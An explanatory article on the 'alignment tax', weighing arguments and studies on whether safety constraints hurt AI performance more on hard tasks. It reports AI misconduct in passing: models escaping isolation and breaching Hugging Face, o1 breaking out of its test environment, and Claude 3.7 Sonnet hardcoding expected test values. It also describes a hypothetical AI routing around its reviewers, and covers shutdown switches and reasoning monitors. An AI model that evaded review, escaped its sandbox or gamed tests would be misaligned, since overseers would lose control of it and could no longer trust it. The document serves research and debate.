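# Do safety constraints cost AI systems more on hard tasks?

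## What a safety constraint is and what it can cost

A safety constraint on an AI system is any training, filter, rule or design requirement meant to prevent harm. For example, a constraint might make a chatbot refuse to explain how to produce a nerve agent, or make a coding assistant ask before it deletes files. Constraints can also interfere with harmless work. The chatbot may refuse to help a toxicologist, and the coding assistant may sit idle overnight waiting for someone to approve a deletion. A constraint's capability cost is how much worse a system performs with the constraint than without it. Developers have usually expressed this cost as a drop in the average score over many tasks, which doesn't show whether the loss is spread evenly or concentrated in the difficult and long tasks.

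### Language models, agents and benchmarks

Most of the systems in question are language models, which are programs that take in text and compute which piece of text is likely to come next. A model can write an answer, an essay or a computer program by adding that piece and repeating the calculation. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first set the weights through pretraining, in which they run the model on an enormous body of text and adjust the weights until its predictions improve. A model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with a list of similar questions.

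Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For a mathematics problem, the procedure can check the answer. For qualities that no program can check, developers ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a second model to predict their choices. That model's predictions serve as the reward.

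An agent is a system that can take actions as well as answer questions. A language model becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and let it repeatedly choose an action and read the result, sometimes for hours. In older work on reinforcement learning, "agent" means any program that acts in an environment, such as a simulated robot. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method that researchers use to compare systems, or two versions of one system.

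### Where constraints act

In safety training, developers train a model further, changing its weights so that it refuses harmful requests or handles them safely. The same weights also hold the model's knowledge and its ability to work through a proof, so changing them for safety can disturb these too.

A filter is a separate classifier that screens requests or outputs and can stop the main model from answering, without changing that model's weights. Some developers use a fallback, which hands the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. A false positive is a harmless request or action that a safeguard blocks, and it leaves the user with a weaker answer or none, however capable the main model is. OpenAI uses classifiers to block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary of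 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). The company offers its stronger capabilities in cyber defence and the life sciences only to vetted specialists.

Agents need constraints on their actions. A developer can limit the files, tools and networks that an agent may touch, or require a person's approval for certain steps. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without an internet connection. It also generally requires its staff to use Auto-Review with Codex, its coding agent. Auto-Review assesses operations that look risky and hands them back to the user. Researchers who work on robots and other control problems often train with a numerical constraint. In constrained reinforcement learning, an agent learns to earn as much reward as possible while keeping a separate measure of harm, such as the rate of collisions, below a limit.

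Other constraints concern the system's goals. Corrigibility is the property of accepting correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for a system. An off switch, by contrast, works from outside the system. OpenAI has one for its research computers, a central service called Control Room, which halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no way to stop. A corrigible system would not try to get round such a switch. This is hard to secure because a system that is off can no longer achieve its goal, so a capable system may have a reason to stay on. There is a body of formal work on what is lost by removing that reason.

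The last group of constraints governs the form of a system's reasoning. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers, and overseers can read that working for signs of trouble. In an example from OpenAI that 日本時事新聞 reports, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that does not. Keeping the working readable may mean giving up training methods that would raise scores but leave the text uninformative.

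Products usually have several of these constraints at once. OpenAI combines alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend), isolation, blocking classifiers and monitoring, so that one layer can limit the damage when another fails. During training, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. After release, it relies more on alignment and classifiers. This layering makes it hard to tell how much each constraint reduces performance. When a released model fails at a chemistry problem, the cause may be its weights, a filter, a missing permission, or the difficulty of the problem itself.

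### The alignment tax

Researchers often call the cost of such measures the alignment tax, or safety tax. The earliest use recorded in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* is from a talk that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave in San Francisco in August 2019. Christiano credited the notion to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI. He described a possible tension between making an AI competent and making it robustly try to do what its user wants, and defined the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". The tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, to all of the system's usefulness. Between these extremes, Christiano thought people could either persuade companies and governments to accept the tax or do research that lowers it.

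Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, compared two imaginary projects that have the same ideas and computing power for building an artificial general intelligence. One hurries but takes care, and the other cuts every corner. Yudkowsky expected the careful project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less, because it needs extra code and testing and cannot always use the fastest method. This estimate is based on analogies with cases such as space probes and secure operating systems, not on measurements. It does not imply that the careful project would produce a less capable system.

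The word "tax" thus covered different losses from early on. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, separated them in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability, meaning that the aligned model scores lower on some capability than the unaligned model. A development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work, including researchers' time, computing and payment for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one aligned well enough to release.

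Leike's figures for the second and third come from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. In what Leike called a rough guess, InstructGPT cost 5 to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3, and most of that expense would have been about the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. The work took about nine months because the steps had to be done in order: collecting prompts and demonstrations, fine-tuning, collecting comparisons, training a reward model, reinforcement learning, and evaluation. With the code and data in place, a later model took about three months.

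Both taxes appeared at OpenAI in 2026. In July, models it was evaluating escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then extended its monitoring, which required about 20% extra computing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The tighter security also took substantial engineering work and delayed research (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*). In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). By November, it had introduced safety reviews before models moved from research to staff use and from staff use to public release, and it acknowledged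 that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

A delay of this kind need not make a model less capable. The question of whether constraints matter more on hard tasks is therefore about the performance tax, which applies every time someone uses the system. But the safety work behind a delay can also lower performance. In September 2026, OpenAI delayed the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the company's head of safety systems. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorized behaviour. If developers meet the bar by training away some of that persistence, the model loses some performance, presumably most on long tasks, where persistence is most useful.

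How much performance a developer can give up depends on how the system is used. Leike argued that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch to a rival. Leike gave DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, as a possible example. It launched with cautious safeguards that blocked some legitimate uses, and rivals with fewer safeguards spread more widely, though the products differed in other ways. Leike thought a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research and have no customers to keep.

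The size of a performance tax also depends on the baseline. Leike uses the pretrained model, and by that measure the tax can be negative. The first version of InstructGPT scored worse than GPT-3 on some question-answering and translation benchmarks, though OpenAI mostly removed this loss by mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning. Yet people who compared answers to everyday prompts preferred a small InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion weights, to the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. That preference is weak evidence about safety constraints as such, because the same fine-tuning taught the model to be helpful, and Leike noted that it leaves out any loss from content restrictions. To isolate the effect of one constraint, researchers need a paired comparison, in which the same model attempts the same tasks with and without it. They can report the result as a difference in scores or, as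 Leike preferred, as the extra computing needed to recover the lost score.

### Difficulty, length and averages

A task's difficulty is how rarely comparable systems or people succeed at it. The rating has to come from a source other than the system under test. If a researcher labels tasks "hard" because the constrained model gets them wrong, that model will do badly on hard tasks by definition.

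Task length, as distinct from difficulty, is the time a task takes a skilled person or the number of steps it takes an agent. Renaming three thousand files by hand is long but easy. A competition problem that requires one unusual idea may have a half-page solution, yet nearly everyone may fail to solve it. Length and difficulty tend to rise together, since a long task has more places to go wrong, but a constraint's effect can depend on one and not the other. A rule that requires approval for every tenth action would interrupt the renaming three hundred times but hardly affect work on the competition problem. Safety training that weakened mathematical reasoning would make the competition problem harder to solve but hardly affect the renaming.

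An average can hide a large loss on hard tasks. In an invented example, a benchmark has 95 easy tasks and 5 hard ones. A model attempts each task many times, and its score on a task is the percentage of attempts that succeed. With a constraint switched on, scores on the easy tasks stay the same, but the score on each hard task falls from 60 to 20. The average across all the tasks falls by 5 × 40 ÷ 100, or 2 points. A constraint that took 2 points from every task would lower the average by the same amount, and a developer might reasonably call either loss small. But for a chemist whose daily work resembles the hard tasks, the first constraint removes two of every three successes.

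The 2-point drop also depends on how many of the benchmark's tasks are hard. If 50 of the 100 were hard, the same constraint would lower the same model's score by 20 points. Five hard tasks are also a small sample. With only one attempt at each, the model would solve about three without the constraint and one with it, and luck alone could easily produce that gap.

Let s₀(d) be the model's success rate on tasks of difficulty d without the constraint, and s₁(d) its success rate with it. The capability cost at that difficulty is c(d) = s₀(d) − s₁(d), and a benchmark's average loss is the sum of these costs, each weighted by the share of tasks at that difficulty. For any one kind of constraint, experiments can test whether c(d) grows with d, and whether the cost grows with length among tasks of equal difficulty. They can do this by running the same model on the same tasks with and without the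 constraint, using difficulty ratings from a separate source.

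## The case that the cost grows with difficulty

Several writers have argued that c(d) rises with d, so that a constraint hurts a system's performance most on the tasks where success is rarest. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue from how a capable system searches for plans. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, argues from the advantages of being free to act. Other arguments rest on the number of solutions a constraint leaves open and on a 2025 theorem about systems that must never be wrong.

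### Search and obstacles

Yudkowsky's main statement of this view is *AGI Ruin*, an essay on MIRI's website about AI systems far more capable than people. It describes a "safe-but-useless" trade-off. People often propose using AI only for some job that sounds safe, and Yudkowsky replies that the job usually takes "very powerful cognition that is not passively safe" or is too modest to matter. He also doubts that developers can remove a dangerous ability and keep a closely related useful one. He argues, for example, that nobody can build a system that drives only red cars, because any method that works for red cars also works for blue ones.

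Soares connected this to task length in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023). In his usage, an AI "wants" an outcome if it reliably brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever goes on inside it. Long projects keep going wrong in unforeseen ways, so a system that finishes them must notice each problem, get past it and return to its target. Soares concluded that such a system would treat an attempt to shut it down as one more problem to get past. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares again argued that an AI needs more initiative for longer tasks.

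In *Deep Deceptiveness*, Soares explained why a constraint might reduce capability, using the example of an imaginary AI that designs experiments for a laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it to drop any line of thought that leads towards deceiving them. The AI finds that long sets of instructions cause long delays. People are reviewing the instructions, but the AI cannot think about avoiding review, so its reasoning keeps stalling. A monitoring process inside the AI treats the stall as a fault and tries a general remedy, translating the problem into an abstract graph and searching for a path to the goal. The search finds that a long request goes through faster on a certain weekday, after a dozen small ones, so the AI has found a way past its reviewers without any single step that looked deceptive.

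Soares calls the details of this story implausible. He argues that teaching an AI to avoid open deception hardly affects its other work, but that teaching it not to recombine useful ways of thinking would be "crippling", because those combinations are much of what makes it intelligent. Even extending the check for deception to abstract graphs might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or route network traffic.

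Together, the essays support the following argument, though neither writer numbers the steps:

1. Hard and long tasks require a search for plans that work, including new plans when something goes wrong.
2. The search relies on general methods, such as simplifying a problem or translating it into another form, which work on obstacles of every kind.
3. A constraint sometimes stands between the system and its goal, and the search then treats it like any other obstacle.
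4. A constraint that blocks only recognisable forms of a forbidden plan leaves similar plans open, and a stronger search is more likely to find them.
5. A constraint that closes all these routes has to weaken the general methods.
6. Hard tasks depend on the general methods more than easy tasks do.
7. Therefore, a constraint strong enough to hold costs more on hard tasks.

Arbital, a website that explains alignment concepts, calls the claim about similar plans "nearest unblocked strategy". According to its article of that name, when designers add a penalty to rule out a system's favourite plan, the next best plan may be the most similar one that escapes the penalty. A copy of the article on the Alignment Forum adds that the problem returns after each patch, whenever the system gains a wider range of possible plans.

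The conclusion applies only to constraints that hold. A safeguard that doesn't reduce performance on a benchmark does not refute it, since Soares expects safeguards on weak systems to look effective and to appear to reduce performance very little. The two writers' evidence mostly concerns constraints that failed. OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem. The OpenAI models behind the Hugging Face break-in went further. These cases support the claim that capable systems get around obstacles, but they do not show how much a firmer constraint would have reduced performance.

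The weakest step in this argument is the claim that a search treats a constraint as an obstacle. An engineer who accepts the building code looks for designs that satisfy it rather than for loopholes. A critical review posted below Soares's essay on long tasks similarly argues that an AI system could want both to complete a long project and to act with integrity, and could put integrity first whenever the two conflict. Its general methods would then be as strong as before, but it would apply them to a smaller set of plans.

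Yudkowsky compares making a system corrigible to training one that has learned arithmetic to hold, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. The system might give that answer in training and abandon it on new problems. He adds that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that lets itself be shut down without trying to cause the shutdown. The comparison suits shutdown better than it suits most rules. A system that reasons generally will keep finding grounds to resist being switched off, whatever its goal. But a rule against reading customers' medical records interferes with few goals, and nothing else the system knows contradicts it.

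The strength of a system's goals also matters. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that developers do not need AI systems with long-term goals that would be safe to pursue extremely hard. He finds Yudkowsky and Soares's concern less worrying for systems of intermediate ability. If such systems try less hard to get around a constraint, a milder constraint will hold, and it should limit their performance less. A system may also produce good plans without pursuing an outcome of its own. A person can ask it which action would best advance a project, ask again whenever something unexpected happens, and later ask about a different project.

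Both writers are arguing about what developers can do with present methods, and neither claims that the trade-off is a law of nature. Yudkowsky thinks that a textbook from a hundred years in the future would let people build an aligned superintelligence in about six months. Soares names one solution that would leave the search intact, which is to build an AI whose goals would not in fact be served by deception.

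*AGI Ruin* also makes a more direct argument about one constraint, the requirement that people understand a plan's effects before the AI carries it out. Yudkowsky argues that an AI whose plans people can fully understand in advance must be much weaker than people in that field. The requirement would cost little on tasks that people could plan themselves, but it would rule out plans that depend on facts they do not know. This is a good reason to expect the cost to grow with difficulty, though it applies less where answers are easy to check. A computer can verify a proof that no person could have found, so a developer who accepts that check in place of human understanding loses no performance, even on the hardest theorems.

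### Systems that may only advise

Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* replies to the proposal that AI systems should only answer questions, leaving people to approve and carry out every action. Branwen calls such a system a tool AI. The usual example is a route planner that suggests roads to a driver, and the corresponding agent is a self-driving car.

Branwen's simplest argument is that an agent can do whatever a tool can. It can learn to act only when acting helps, and otherwise just give its answer. With enough training data to learn this, an agent should match or beat a tool at every level of difficulty. The argument implies that the capability cost, c(d), is never below zero, but not that it grows with difficulty.

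To argue that the cost grows with difficulty, Branwen uses examples of learning. A learner that chooses its own data can ask about the cases it is least sure of. On one simple problem, reaching an error rate of ε takes a number of examples proportional to 1/ε if they are drawn at random, but proportional to log(1/ε) if the learner chooses them. The gap therefore widens as the target error rate falls. If the constants are ignored and the logarithm has base 2, an error rate of 1% takes about 100 random examples or 7 chosen ones, and an error rate of 0.1% takes about 1,000 or 10.

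Task length has a similar effect. Branwen imagines a program that is supposed to learn to grip an object from a collection of random robot-arm movements. The collection probably contains no successful grips, because a grip takes a long sequence of precise movements. If only one of ten possible movements is right at each step, random attempts succeed once in a hundred times on a two-step task and once in a million on a six-step task. An agent can instead build on partial progress by repeating its best attempt so far with variations. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, reached professional strength by predicting human moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

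Branwen concludes that "the gap probably grows" as computers and datasets get larger and tasks get harder. Branwen is right to say "probably", because most of these examples concern freedom during training. A developer can let a system play millions of games in training and then allow it only to recommend moves to a person, without making its recommendations worse. Branwen also counts as actions many choices that no safety constraint forbids, such as which part of an image to examine closely or how long to keep computing. Finally, Branwen compares a system that is allowed no actions with one that is allowed any action, whereas a spending limit or a ban on deleting files removes only a few.

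The need for human approval more closely resembles real constraints. Branwen applies Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one step of a process helps less as the other steps take up more of the total time. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, improving the program can at most double the speed of those decisions. Human judgment can also become a source of error. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, players were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, including misclicks.

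These costs rise with the system's ability, but not necessarily with the difficulty of the task. A one-hour wait for approval doubles the time a one-hour job takes, but adds less than 1% to a week-long one. Approval costs more on hard tasks if they require more approvals, or if the reviewer is more likely to reject a good plan because they cannot follow it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* replies that state-of-the-art intelligence is very often unnecessary. Developers can limit a system's autonomy, generality or intelligence to suit the job. A robotic lawn mower acts alone but can do little besides mow, and a self-driving car could outperform every human driver while being unable to do anything else. This is a good answer for most of the work people give AI, but it doesn't refute Branwen's claim about hard tasks, because it keeps limited systems away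 from the jobs where the limits would matter.

### When few solutions exist

A constraint removes options, and a hard task may have few good ones. Branwen notes that good moves in Go are a tiny fraction of possible moves. If a rule removes one of the few plans that work, that plan may have no good substitute.

Suppose a constraint forbids each working plan independently with probability 0.2. If a task has k working plans, the constraint forbids all of them with probability 0.2ᵏ.

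| Working plans | Chance that none remains |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.8% |
| 20 | about 1 in 95 trillion |

If a safety constraint has a one-in-five chance of ruling out any given plan, independently of the others, a task with 20 working plans will almost surely keep at least one, while a task with a single working plan will become impossible one time in five.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that each plan is forbidden independently of the others. Real rules forbid whole classes of action. If all 20 plans need internet access, a ban on it rules them all out at once. With a 20% chance that such a ban applies, the task with 20 plans is as likely to become impossible as the task with one.

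The calculation also assumes that the system will find any working plan that the constraint allows. If the system can instead try only one plan, picked at random, and fails when that plan is forbidden, the constraint removes a fifth of its successes on average, whether the task has one working plan or 20. Having many working plans therefore reduces the loss only if the system can search well enough to find one that is allowed.

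The number of solutions a task has is also an unreliable guide to its difficulty. Nearly everyone can name the capital of France, which has one right answer, while an unsolved problem in mathematics may have dozens of possible proofs, all far beyond most people. Safety constraints also tend to target particular subjects and actions. A difficult theorem in number theory might have a single short proof that no safety rule affects, while an easy question about household chemicals might set off a filter. The argument is therefore strongest for hard tasks that are close to what the constraints forbid, such as finding a flaw in a computer network without being allowed to test it.

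### A proof that safety and generality conflict

The arguments so far give reasons to expect a cost without proving that one must exist. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, proved a conflict of a more limited kind. They consider systems that either answer a problem or abstain by answering "don't know", and they define three properties:

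- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may abstain as often as it likes.
- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe, whether their reasons are proofs, tests or something else.
- A system is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if, for every problem to which a human has a provably correct solution, it has some chance above zero of solving the problem too.

According to the theorem, no system can have all three properties. The proof adapts methods used by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. Gödel used his to show that some true statements cannot be proved within a given formal system, and Turing used his to show that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

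The simplest version of the proof uses a system A that always finishes its work and gives the same answer each time. A new program runs A on the question of whether the program itself always stops. If A answers yes, the program runs forever. If A gives any other answer, the program stops at once. A "yes" would therefore be false, so a safe A cannot give it, and the program stops. Anyone who assumes that A is safe can prove this by the same reasoning, but A cannot give the correct answer without making it false. The full proof also covers systems that use randomness or might not finish.

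Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result from checking programs to planning, where the system must find moves that lead to a goal or prove that none exist. They also extend it to graph reachability, where the system must determine whether one point in a network connects to another. For a network of size T, they construct a case in which the system must answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly T steps, although a person can show that no connection exists with a short proof whose length doesn't depend on T. They prove a similar limit under a weaker standard that lets the system give probabilities that are only roughly right. A later version of the paper adds the task of checking whether a program ever enters a harmful state.

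This definition of safety describes few real constraints. A model that refuses to help with a weapon may still make mistakes about history, and filtering the requests it receives doesn't prevent them. The published version of the paper, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, replaces "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning", which describes the result better. The nearest real case is a program that checks software for an aircraft or a power station and must abstain whenever it could be wrong.

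Even for such a checker, the theorem does not show that the cost grows with difficulty. The problem the system fails on has a short proof that a person can follow, so it is easy by human standards. Dropping the safety requirement would not help either. In the simple version, a system allowed to make false claims also fails on the program built around it, because the program runs forever if the system answers "yes" and stops if it answers "no". Panigrahy and Sharan note that their result concerns the worst case, and that a safe system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

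*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that an algorithm can check a general system's alignment at one fixed moment, but that no algorithm can guarantee the result will still hold as the system changes itself. Permanent certification is possible only for narrow systems. A developer who insisted on permanent certification would therefore lose every task that needs a general system, probably including many of the hardest. Testing each new version before release avoids that loss.

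### What to expect if the view is right

These arguments lead to different predictions, and some could be right where others are wrong.

- **Difficulty:** In paired comparisons, a constraint that reliably prevents the forbidden behaviour should lower success more on tasks that an independent source rates as harder.
- **Strength:** Tightening a constraint until systems can no longer get round it should raise its cost on hard tasks faster than on easy ones. Constraints that stay cheap on hard tasks should fail more often as systems improve.
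- **Kind of training:** Training that discourages broad ways of reasoning should do more damage to hard work than training against a few specific outputs.
- **Freedom to act:** Systems that may only advise should fall further behind agents as tasks come to depend on trying things and seeing what happens.
- **Number of solutions:** Among equally difficult tasks, those with fewer acceptable solutions should suffer more, unless a single rule removes all the solutions at once.
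- **Checking:** A requirement for human understanding should cost most on hard tasks whose answers people cannot easily check, and little on hard tasks with a mechanical test.

Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem adds no prediction about refusals, filters or permissions. The clearest evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would be a constraint that highly capable systems do not bypass, even when bypassing it would help them, and that hinders them no more on the hardest tasks than on easy ones.

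## The case that the cost is small, temporary or unrelated to difficulty

The opposing case combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others. Several research teams attribute the loss of capability to flawed training methods and think better methods can remove it. Some researchers report safety work that makes models more capable. Finally, the loss may depend on a task's subject rather than its difficulty. A constraint might block hard work in virology because it resembles misuse, but not equally hard work in number theory.

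### Losses that better training removes

Early experiments on language models suggested that safety constraints would reduce large models' performance only a little. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested a constraint that needed no training. Before each task, they added a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. On two tests of writing short Python programs, the prompt lowered small models' scores but raised those of the models with 13 billion and 52 billion weights. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it lowered scores slightly at every model size, though changing the question format affected scores much more. The constraint was mild, since none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request. Askell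 and colleagues warned that stronger measures might still reduce performance.

OpenAI's InstructGPT lost more performance. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports how far mixing in pretraining text reversed the losses from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The table gives the largest model's scores, out of 100, for how closely its words match a reference answer.

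| Benchmark | Examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | After RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | No | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2 | Yes | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | No | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | Yes | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | No | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French-to-English translation | Yes | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

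The repair worked completely on SQuADv2 when the prompt contained examples, but on DROP without examples it recovered only about 2 of the 14 points lost. Fine-tuning may have changed how the model phrased its answers, which matters on a test that compares words, though the remaining loss also looks like damage that persists on hard tasks, since GPT-3 scored lowest on DROP to begin with. A version that Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned only on demonstrations could evidently still do the reasoning, because it scored 15.8 on DROP without examples and 35.9 with them, slightly better than GPT-3 with examples.

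Ouyang and colleagues tried a simpler repair on their smallest model, penalising it for drifting from the original GPT-3's behaviour. Even 100 times the usual penalty did not recover the lost scores. The choice of training text mattered more than how far the model's behaviour drifted.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes training that specifically targeted harmful requests, which InstructGPT's did not. Paid workers sought help from a model in some conversations and tried to provoke harmful answers in others. Their choices between pairs of answers provided the data for training models of up to 52 billion weights. After this training, small models scored much lower on an average of seven benchmarks. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion weights scored higher than before when the prompt contained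 no examples, and about the same when it did. Without examples, they improved on both the easier and the harder set of ARC, a collection of school science questions.

Bai and colleagues also varied how much weight their reward models gave to harmlessness. Raising that weight tenfold cut accuracy at judging helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggested that larger models are less prone to forgetting old skills when they learn new ones.

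These results show that the cost falls as models grow, but not that it is the same for easy and hard tasks. A school science question that is hard for a small model may be easy for a large one. If a constraint reduces performance most near the limit of a model's ability, large models would show no loss on these benchmarks but would still do worse on harder ones. The workers had also mostly talked to models with 52 billion weights, so the training data may have suited the largest model best. Bai and colleagues compared their trained models with raw pretrained ones, so a gain from learning to be helpful could have hidden a loss from learning to be harmless.

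In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked how a model's abilities changed during training. They used OpenLLaMA-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions. In each round, the model wrote several answers to every prompt, a reward model scored them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. Stopping training early reduced the loss of ability but also resulted in a lower reward.

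Lin and colleagues found that one of the simplest remedies they compared, averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF, worked best. It preserved more ability for a given reward than nearly all the alternatives, including penalties on changing the weights. It also beat replaying pretraining text on two of three benchmarks, even when there was four times as much replayed text as RLHF data. They then improved the method by averaging the early, middle and late layers of the network in different proportions. On Zephyr-7B-β, an existing 7-billion-weight model, this raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9 and the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%. They acknowledged that they had reduced the loss of ability but not eliminated it.

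*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) calls the cost still significant but reports almost no loss on seven general benchmarks with a new safety training method. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) treats the cost as a form of forgetting and limits how much safety training can disturb earlier abilities. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic alignment text to pretraining and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities. A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

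The survey also discusses the "shallow alignment hypothesis", which holds that some safety training changes a model's refusals more readily than its knowledge or reasoning. If so, the loss might be small. Researchers have traced refusal to localised components in particular models, so a developer might be able to change those components and leave the rest nearly untouched. The evidence is limited to those models and does not show that reasoning is always unaffected.

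The dispute with Yudkowsky and Soares is about constraints that keep holding as systems become more capable, so these repairs do not settle it. If the cost comes from a fault in the methods, developers should be able to lower it on the hardest tasks as well as the easy ones without making systems less safe.

The cost may also disappear for only one generation of models. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike expects that the techniques that align current models will at some point be inadequate for more capable ones. He points in particular to tasks so hard that people struggle to judge the results, and developers would need AI systems to help. A developer could therefore remove the cost from one model and see it return in the next, starting with the hardest tasks.

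### Safety work that raises capability

A negative alignment tax is a gain in performance from a safety measure. Some writers use the broader term "alignment windfall" for safety work that also benefits a company commercially within months, for example by making its product more reliable. A windfall need not raise benchmark scores, but in both cases the developer has a selfish reason to adopt the measure.

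The best-known example is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study of how to train reward models for mathematics. Under outcome supervision, the reward model learns only whether each solution reached the right final answer. Under process supervision, people mark the individual steps, and the reward model learns to spot the first mistake. Lightman and colleagues considered process supervision safer because it rewards reasoning that people have endorsed. Outcome supervision can reward a model for reaching the right answer by bad reasoning, or for exploiting the scoring.

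They collected about 800,000 labels on steps from 75,000 solutions, written by a model based on GPT-4. To test a reward model, they had it choose the best of many solutions to each problem and checked the final answer. The process-supervised model chose correctly on 78.2% of 500 competition-style problems from a benchmark called MATH, well ahead of the outcome-supervised one. It also won on recent exams that the models could not have seen in training:

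| Exam | Problems | Outcome supervision | Process supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (mathematics competitions) | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% |

The two large reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, which made the comparison unfair. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment in which only the type of supervision differed, using the large process-supervised model in place of human markers. Process supervision again did better at every amount of data they tried.

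Lightman and colleagues' explanation for the gain from process supervision gives a reason to expect a larger gain on harder problems. Nearly every attempt at a hard problem contains an error, so marking the answer wrong gives the reward model little information, while marking the step that failed gives it much more. An earlier comparison on grade-school mathematics had found little difference in final performance between the methods, although Lightman and colleagues attributed this to the smaller amount of data. Their results do not show a clear trend with difficulty. When they sorted the MATH problems into five groups by how often the solution-writing model succeeded, process supervision was ahead in every group. On the exams, its lead was smallest on the AMC, the hardest of the four for both reward models, but that 4-point lead amounts to only about three problems.

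When training data is limited, a constrained system can outperform an unconstrained one, because a restriction on training can direct a model towards better methods. Branwen's argument that a constrained system can at best equal an unconstrained one does not rule this out, because it assumes ample training data.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, object that much of what researchers call safety progress is ordinary progress in capability. They gave 26 chat models a single capability score, based on the combination of 12 benchmarks along which the models differed most. They then checked whether models with higher capability scores also did better on safety benchmarks. On about half of the safety benchmarks, the two rose together closely. A correlation of 100% would mean that both scores ranked the models in the same order:

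| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

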